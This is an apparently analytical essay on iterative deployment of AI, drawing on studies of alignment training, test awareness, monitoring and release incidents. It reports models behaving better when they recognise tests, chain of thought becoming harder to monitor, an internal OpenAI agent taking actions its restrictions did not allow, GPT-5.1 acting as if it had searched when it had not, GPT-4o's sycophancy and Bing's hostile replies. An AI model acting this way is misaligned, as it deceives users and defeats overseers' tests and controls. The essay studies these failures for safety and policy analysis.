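| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

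The last result is the most encouraging for the continuity claim. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, yet training on them changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. This depended on the quality of the advice. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers, then rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

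Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The researchers warned that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had used this kind of training on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, that model still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

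Sonnet 4.5's good scores may have a second cause. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research into the inner workings of models, says the model got a perfect result on Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised that it was being tested. Both explanations could be true, since a model trained on thousands of artificial dilemmas may well become better at spotting them. Either way, a developer can see a failure, train against it and get a clean result while the underlying fault remains. Under iterative deployment, developers could then carry false confidence from one system to the next.

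Researchers disagree about how long the effects of good training last. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months earlier, describes a similar experiment that failed. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly. They gave a third copy neither set, then trained all three in reasoning.

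The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In realistic conversations, though, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and on agentic tasks all three copies were indistinguishable on average. The later reasoning training had a larger effect than the documents.

The results may differ partly because the companies used different exercises in the later reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic's exercises aimed to make the model harmless, so they encouraged the same behavior as the documents. OpenAI used mathematics, coding and question-answering, and deliberately left out safety training. The companies also used different documents, and neither experiment shows which difference mattered. But developers are expanding the kind of training OpenAI used because it improves ability, so OpenAI's negative result matters for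 future systems.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested more directly whether a fix works on other models. They had AI agents search for training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents used. This is evidence that fixes carry over, but it covers only failures researchers can already measure well, and a new generation of models usually differs from the last in more than size.

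Anthropic's researchers do not treat the problem as solved. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every Anthropic model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but wrote that they had no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments from May show that training can affect behaviour well beyond its examples, but Lindsey's account suggests that it often doesn't in practice.

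Monitoring is also becoming harder. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that, without written reasoning, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of short problems, while the earlier GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. Both companies noticed the decline in monitorability by comparing successive models, which gives developers some warning, but they also learn less about the next system from a method they relied on for the last one.

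None of this evidence covers the hardest cases, which are still to come. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current models to be fairly well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. *Returning to ARC* gives a reason for such worry. Even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control expect these methods to fail once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the methods may well fail together. If so, a long run of successes with weaker models would be weak evidence of how close the failure was.

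### The gap between internal and public systems

Even if lessons carry over between systems with similar capabilities, successive public releases may not be that similar. Suppose, for example, that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimate. Over *t* months between releases, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/4). The increase would be smaller with the older doubling time of seven months.

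| Time between two systems | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |

If a company's best system improves eightfold over a year and the company releases it every two months, each release is about 1.4 times better than the last. If the company releases nothing until the end of the year, the public gets the eightfold improvement all at once. The company's own staff could have used every version in between, so progress that looks sudden to the public would look gradual to them.

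A company could also hold back every system for a year and still release one every two months. The steps between public releases would stay small, but the lessons would arrive late. By the time users found a fault, engineers would already be working on a system with eight times the horizon. These comparisons don't measure how dangerous a step is, since a model can double its horizon without failing in any new way.

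Anthropic's releases in 2026 were close to the two-month case. Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026) lists Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, and Fable and Mythos 5.1 in August. Not all of these are successive versions of one model, but Fable 5.1 came about two months after Fable 5. Anthropic seems to have met Trager's condition of frequent releases, at least that summer. His condition of small changes is harder to judge, because a model's behaviour can change a little or a lot between versions.

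OpenAI has published more about what happens before release. *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the company was running experiments on Astra-class models in July and August. On 7 August it restricted them to more secure research environments because of early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. Outsiders had tested GPT-6 Astra by early December, under five months after the July experiments. That gap would be a little over one doubling in the example above, but it may have been longer because OpenAI does not say when work on the model began.

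The company's staff also had far more practice with agents than most people, and little of that experience reaches the public along with the model. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. The staff could also see where agents still needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

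This internal use could widen the gap. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, though it expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. If research speeds up, task length will double in less time, so it will grow more during a six-month delay before release than it does now. OpenAI also wrote that it could not assume safety work would keep pace.

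The known gaps in 2026 are mostly months long, but they are based only on systems that companies chose to release or describe, so the evidence would not include a system that a company has kept secret for a year.

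## What releases revealed that testing had missed

The discovery claim is that real use reveals failures that testing before release misses. Developers can point to many examples, but the claim counts against a pause only if they could not have found the failures some other way. If a company never tested for a fault, or released a system although its testers had noticed something wrong, better testing would have been enough, and companies can improve their testing during a pause. If a few hundred users would have found the fault, the company did not need to release the system to millions.

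OpenAI and Microsoft have described four cases, from 2020 to 2026, in enough detail to check this.

### Why tests differ from use

Before a release, evaluators have to guess what people will do with a system. They usually test it with single questions or short exchanges, but some users talk to a chatbot for hours and some agents work for days. Some users will also try to defeat the safeguards, in ways the testers did not think of. Bengio and colleagues report that rewording a harmful request, for instance by putting it in the past tense, can get past a model's safety training.

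Test format also affects results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Testing a model on its own can also give a wrong estimate of how safe it will be as an agent with tools. A model can also score well and still behave badly. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

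A newer difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use, and may behave better when they think someone is checking. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common since January 2025, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. OpenAI researchers measured it in GPT-5.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared records of ordinary ChatGPT conversations with records of standard tests:

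| Sign of awareness | Ordinary use | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the record and classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The first row shows only that the tests are easy to recognise. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, and the model taking the test may not have considered whether it was being tested. The other two rows are more worrying because they record what the tested model wrote in its reasoning.

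### The misuse of GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it was especially worried about influence operations, in which governments or other groups spread misleading political content. It had studied the danger with outside experts and designed its rules and detection tools around the risks that such research predicted. It also capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because people running earlier campaigns had written long misleading texts by hand.

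By March 2022 OpenAI had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A pilot study of longer outputs showed that OpenAI's cap on output length had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

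OpenAI found that academic benchmarks often did not reflect the misuse it saw. Some covered only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions even though customers used GPT-3 to write text. OpenAI developed its own measures of toxic text and trained classifiers to flag content that broke its rules. It then used the classifiers to filter the training data for later models. It did not say how long each discovery took, but admitted that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy.

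The misuse of GPT-3 is a good example of a release revealing what testing had missed. OpenAI had foreseen some of the misuse but had not expected it to be so common. An employee could probably have got the model to write racist role-play in an afternoon, but OpenAI needed outside users with their own motives to find out how many people would want it.

Most of what OpenAI learned came from a limited release, though. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and developers had to join a waitlist until shortly before OpenAI published these findings.

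OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected. Medical spam may be easier to detect than careful propaganda, so the original fear of propaganda may have been more justified than the count suggests.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the testing done before then. In late summer 2022, staff from Microsoft and OpenAI began trying to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot. Specialists then attacked the chatbot itself in several rounds, while other testers looked for faults without trying to break it. Microsoft also had an AI play the user in simulated conversations, based on templates for different kinds of harmful content. Its new safety measures covered harmful content, unsupported statements and attempts to get around the safeguards.

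The problems that made the news came from long personal conversations. In a two-hour chat, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also insulted an Associated Press reporter and compared him to Hitler, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* soon linked such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

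Microsoft limited each session to five questions and answers on 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). The company explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found what they wanted within five, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the limit to six and let users choose between more precise and more creative replies. The limit was a sensible emergency measure that kept users away from the conditions in which the model misbehaved, but it did not repair the model.

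*Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to believe, since any employee could have had a two-hour conversation with the chatbot. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, gave NPR the more plausible explanation that the company had not expected people to talk to a search engine for hours about personal matters. Microsoft had learned something about its users, and it could have used that knowledge to write a test.

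Microsoft had also received warnings from a smaller trial in India, where it had been testing Sydney, a chatbot built on earlier models, since late 2020. On 23 November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). Another user wrote that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) writes in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that the customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the complaint was about.

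Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. But Bloomberg (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix such responses. The people tuning the models and the people planning the launch may not have known the same things. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

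The complaints from India concerned an older model, so they do not prove that the February chatbot would fail in the same way. But they gave Microsoft good reason to test for hostile replies in long conversations. The wider preview was useful mainly because journalists joined it and the company could not overlook what they published.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought Microsoft had released the chatbot irresponsibly, but he also told NPR that if a company tries to anticipate every kind of interaction, a competitor may launch first. The pressure to launch quickly would be weaker if every company had to halt releases at the same time, so testing during such a pause might reveal some of the faults that companies now find after release.

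### ChatGPT's flattering update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, and was much franker in the second.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, in training the model, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the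 main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

The second post also explains why OpenAI's checks did not stop the update:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, called an A/B test because it compares two versions, people seemed to like the new model.
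- Expert testers who had talked to the model did not report sycophancy as such, but some said that it "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its changed tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had reacted favourably, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI noticed and reversed the mistake quickly. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics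 are good, and in some cases have volunteers try a new version first.

OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. But it already knew sycophancy was a risk and could have tested for it before release. It had discussed sycophancy in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, had a section against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher and a co-author of the company's 2022 post on GPT-3, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model with goals so clearly different from the ones the company wanted.

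The A/B test is the part of this case that fits least well with the claim that releases reveal what testing missed. It measured real use, but it misled OpenAI because the people in the trial liked the fault. Similarly, 71% of Bing's testers gave its AI-powered answers a thumbs up in the week of the strange conversations. Real use reveals a failure only if the company measures the right thing or users recognise the failure and complain.

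The full release produced enough evidence to outweigh the favorable metrics. OpenAI also learned from real use that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. It could hardly have learned this in a laboratory, but people were already doing it with the earlier public versions, so OpenAI could have discovered it without releasing this update.

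### The long-running model of 2026

The strongest case for learning from use comes from OpenAI's internal use of a long-running model, the same one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In 2026, the company suspended its staff's access to the model after it had sometimes done things, in pursuit of its tasks, that its instructions or restrictions did not allow. OpenAI's evaluations had missed this behavior, partly because the company had designed many of its safety controls to judge single actions, and a series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable.

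OpenAI does not say how long staff had used the model before it suspended their access, but by 20 July limited access had been back for several weeks. OpenAI had also turned the incidents into new evaluations and found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training the model to remember them better helped it stay aligned for longer. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

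To check the repairs, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a model does not always repeat its behaviour and OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions exactly. The company also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access. It found that improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is a better sign, because training against a test sometimes raises the score without improving much else.

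OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It showed the value of monitoring a model at work and having a way to stop it. It is much weaker support for releasing models to the public, because OpenAI found the failures, repaired them and tested the repairs while only some of its own employees had access. OpenAI could have learned the same things even if a law had forbidden every new public release that year.

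By contrast, if OpenAI had halted training before it built the model, nobody would have seen how it fails. Supporters of a pause can reply that the failures would not have happened either, and that nobody would need to know about them until someone built such a model. Whether it is better to learn about them early depends on how safely a company can contain the model while studying it.

By using an agent internally, a company can learn how it goes wrong in research and programming, but not much about how strangers will misuse it or come to depend on it. OpenAI's employees are technically skilled and mostly want the company's models to work well. They do not send medical spam, and few are likely to turn to an unreleased research model in a personal crisis. A company needs outside users to learn about these problems, though the GPT-3 case suggests that a limited number may be enough.

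OpenAI seems to have built this distinction into its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. The company tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour during internal deployment, then adds protection against misuse at scale when outsiders get access.

### Rehearsing a release

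If use reveals more than tests do, developers could try to make their tests more like use. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. They removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the messages came from real people, the simulated conversations looked to a model much more like ordinary use than like a test.

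The researchers applied the simulation to several models in the GPT-5 series and compared its predictions with what happened after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, it correctly predicted an increase or a decrease 84% of the time. For those that OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual prompts.

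OpenAI missed a fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period they studied. A simulation they ran afterwards revealed the fault, so in this case OpenAI had not needed to release GPT-5.1 to discover it. However, this was only one fault, and it was fairly common.

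The method predicted exact rates much less successfully. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator trick per 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The researchers attributed most of the largest errors to differences between their test environment and the real service, and engineers can reduce those differences.

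Rare failures are harder to catch, because a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Such a fault may be the one that matters most. Old conversations also don't show what people will do with a new ability, so OpenAI could not have learned from them in 2020 that spammers wanted GPT-3.

Agents are hard to test before release because they act on files and websites, and an untested agent acting on real ones could cause the harm that developers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and gave it aids such as a copy of the code that the original agent had worked on. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. A third model then tried to tell a real session from a simulated one. When the second model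 had all the aids, the third picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Developers may therefore be able to find some failures like those of the long-running model before any employee uses the system.

These rehearsals still depend on earlier releases, because people must first have had the original conversations. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly count that in its favour. But the conversations can come from systems that are already public, which people would keep using during a halt to training or new releases. Outsiders can do a rougher version without a developer's help. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

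### The cost of learning from users

When a company learns from a release, other people bear some of the harm, and they have not always agreed to the risk. Bing's testers had joined a waitlist for a preview. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI did not announce the sycophantic update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The people who received medical spam written with GPT-3 were not OpenAI's customers. Most users probably found the flattery a nuisance for a few days, but some were asking for advice in a crisis, and families have since linked deaths to chatbots. Keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk to outsiders, as a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face showed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the incident.

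Release can also change later models in ways that nobody chose. OpenAI deliberately used people's ratings as a reward when it trained the GPT-4o update. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, argue that something similar happens without ratings. People publish the AI outputs they like and discard the rest. Developers then train the next model on text from the web, including the outputs that earlier users selected. GPT-3.5, for example, learned from web text that included outputs of GPT-3.

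The researchers simulated this loop with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and three kinds of planning puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing rovers on Mars, and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a maze. The model attempted 1,000 puzzles of each kind. A program, standing in for users, kept only the correct solutions. If a puzzle had several, the program kept the one with the shortest plan. The researchers trained the model on these solutions and those from earlier rounds to produce the next "generation", which attempted the same puzzles.

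After five generations, the number of puzzles solved had risen by 196% for the blocks, 401% for the rovers and 196% for Sokoban. The later models also found longer plans. The original model's solutions to the block puzzles mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. To check that the selection mattered, the researchers repeated the block experiment without discarding anything:

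| Generation | Blocks puzzles solved, with selection | Without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 71.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 79.3 |

The fifth model in the first column learned from only 356 solutions, while the one in the second column learned from 4,017 attempts, both correct and incorrect. Most of the improvement therefore came from the choice of examples.

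Corrêa and colleagues also proved that training on selected outputs is a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes *N* attempts, and attempt *i* earns a reward *Rᵢ* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning, adjusts the model in the direction

(1/*N*) Σ *Rᵢ* ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*),

where π(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gives answer *yᵢ* to puzzle *xᵢ*, and ∇ log π is the change to its weights that would make that answer more likely. Every incorrect attempt has a reward of zero and drops out of the sum. What remains is the average over the correct attempts, multiplied by the share of attempts that were correct. Ordinary training on the correct attempts alone moves the weights in exactly the same direction. A second proof extends the result to training sets that include the outputs of earlier generations, which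 count with different weights.

Whoever selects the outputs in effect sets a reward, even if they don't mean to. In the experiment, the reward was for correct, short plans. On the web, it is for whatever people choose to share, which may be useful code or something flattering or outrageous. The researchers warn that this hidden reward could work against a model's safety training, and that a bias in the selection could grow over the generations. Developers would find this reward hard to control because nobody has written it down.

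The experiment does not show that this has happened. It involved no human users and did not measure safety, and its checking program recognised correct answers perfectly, which people on the internet cannot do. Developers also mix AI outputs with much other text and filter what they collect, so the effect in a commercial model could be small. The proof applies to the selected outputs and does not establish how much they matter when a model is also trained on other data.

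A pause in training would not break the feedback loop between models' outputs and later training data. People would keep posting the outputs they liked from existing models, and developers would find those outputs on the web when they resumed training.

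## Has society adapted as AI was released?

The adaptation claim is that people and institutions adjust to AI by living with it, and that they do so in time. For example, the public can learn what AI does well and when to distrust it. Legislators can pass binding rules and give someone the power to enforce them. Engineers can build technical defences, for instance by repairing software that AI would help criminals attack. Schools can change how they teach and test students, and employers can retrain people whose work AI takes over.

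People can use AI without adapting to it, but usage is much easier to count than adaptation. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users in early 2026. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives more than 900 million for ChatGPT alone by April, up from 500 million a year earlier. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%, so many people who will have to live with AI's effects have had little practice with it.

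Altman told the Senate that people would learn to doubt AI-made content as they had learned to doubt edited photographs. The Pew Research Center's survey *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) partly supports him. It found that 76% of American adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

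According to OpenAI, users send ChatGPT over 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. This is an example of people adapting to AI by using it, but it amounts to about one message a month for every 60 weekly users, and the count does not measure how often ChatGPT answers correctly.

### The response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. New York City's schools blocked it in January 2023, then dropped the ban in May and began looking for ways to teach with it. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023. That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes.

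This is the best evidence for the first half of the claim. Outside developers had been building on GPT-3 since 2020, but governments had paid it little attention. The technology behind ChatGPT was only a moderate advance on what those developers already had. The difference was that a senator or a head teacher could now try it for free. If OpenAI hadn't released it, the summit and the institutes would probably have come later, if at all.

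Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have also lasted, though both have changed their names. They do useful work testing new models, and the US center examined GPT-5.5 before its release.

But ChatGPT didn't cause everything that followed it. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and several of the letter's best-known signatories had worried about advanced AI for years. The ChatGPT case also doesn't show that every later system needs a similar release. Once legislators knew AI mattered, they could learn about the next model from a briefing or a test report. In 2026 they reacted strongly to a model the public could not use.

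### How long the law took

Some official responses came within weeks and others took years.

| What became public | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Italy's privacy regulator orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, March 2023; ChatGPT returns in April | 4 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, October 2023; President Trump revokes the order in January 2025 | 7 months |
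| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, takes effect, January 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses are due to begin, December 2027 and August 2028 | at least 5 years |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A US executive order calls for a voluntary scheme of early government access to top models, June 2026 | 2 months |
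| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw both, 12 June; access returns on 1 July | under 2 weeks |

The order of events does not prove that each release caused the response that followed it. The EU's duties for high-risk AI, for example, cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where companies used AI long before ChatGPT. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

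Officials acted fastest when they could use powers they already had. Italy's regulator relied on existing privacy law, and the Commerce Department used export controls. Laws written for AI took years, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them.

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. Over that period, the length of tasks that AI agents could do grew about 24-fold, by METR's older and slower estimate of a doubling every seven months. Legislators had therefore learned from an earlier generation of systems than the one their rules first applied to. This doesn't make the duties obsolete, because a broadly worded law can still fit later systems.

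The US acted much more quickly in June 2026. Under the executive order, companies can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But after Anthropic had to withdraw its two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the country had a licensing system in practice. A defender of the adaptation claim can fairly point out that a government that had done little about GPT-3 could now stop a release within days. However, the response was improvised, using a tool Congress had designed for other purposes.

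Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Releasing AI systems helps with this dilemma because it produces evidence, but makes it worse if new systems arrive faster than anyone can study the old ones.

OpenAI's own head of global affairs doubted in September 2026 that institutions were keeping up with AI. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the window for safeguards was closing "before AI capabilities outpace the institutions responsible for governing them". He called for mandatory national rules and said that frontier laboratories still largely set their own. He hoped that, without a federal law, similar state laws would add up to a national standard, and he listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's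 SB 315 among those OpenAI had supported.

### Customers, investors and lobbyists

Wide release may also make rules harder to pass. A company that sells AI to millions of people has revenue to protect and money to spend on lobbying. Its business customers build products on its models and don't want to lose them, and its investors expect growth. On this view, society learns about AI from each release, but each release also strengthens the groups that will oppose rules based on what it learns.

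The EU's postponement of the AI Act gives this argument some support. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, asked for a two-year delay. Most of these companies used AI rather than developing frontier models, so the pressure came from the kind of customers that release creates. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the Act were also late, which gave officials another reason to wait.

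California is a second example. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. But a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lobbying was one of several influences on these outcomes.

There is also evidence against the argument. In September 2026, Lehane endorsed four more California bills, on auditors, independent safety assessment, young users and the screening of synthetic DNA. He said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He also gave a commercial reason for regulation, saying people will not adopt a technology they do not trust. The US government also made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already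 using, so a large customer base did not protect the company.

Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so keeping systems in the laboratory would not have kept money out of AI. Without products, though, AI companies would have had far less revenue and far fewer customers to argue on their behalf. Commercial interests seem to have delayed and narrowed rules more than they have prevented them. Delay alone is a serious problem if the claim that society adapts depends on rules arriving in time.

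### From exposure to resilience

In April 2026 OpenAI added "resilience" to its principles, which Altman called "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment". The new part was work that no single laboratory can do alone, and Altman gave two examples. An extremely capable model might make it easier to create a pathogen, so society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. As models get better at hacking, defenders need to use them quickly to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse).

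In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, defined AI resilience as the organisations, systems and people that let society anticipate, withstand, adapt to and quickly recover from disruption by AI (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). They compared it with the seat belts, driving licences, crash tests and traffic laws that made cars safe enough for general use.

The older argument was that people would adjust to the technology through exposure to it. The resilience principle is that people should build specific defences, in some cases before anyone encounters the danger, since people cannot get used to engineered pathogens, for example, by living with weak ones. The principle therefore fills a gap in the adaptation argument, but accepting it means accepting that exposure is not enough.

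The comparison with cars is only partly reassuring. Society did adapt to cars by living with them, but it did so slowly. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford began selling the Model T, and a great many people died on the roads in between. Society could adapt slowly because each crash harmed only a tiny part of it, and because the cars of 1938 were not vastly more powerful than those of 1928.

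Altman and Pachocki seem to recognise the timing problem. They want an international body that can coordinate action, including slowing frontier development so that resilience, safety and alignment "can keep pace". Altman had also written in April that OpenAI might at times have to give up some of its users' freedom for more resilience.

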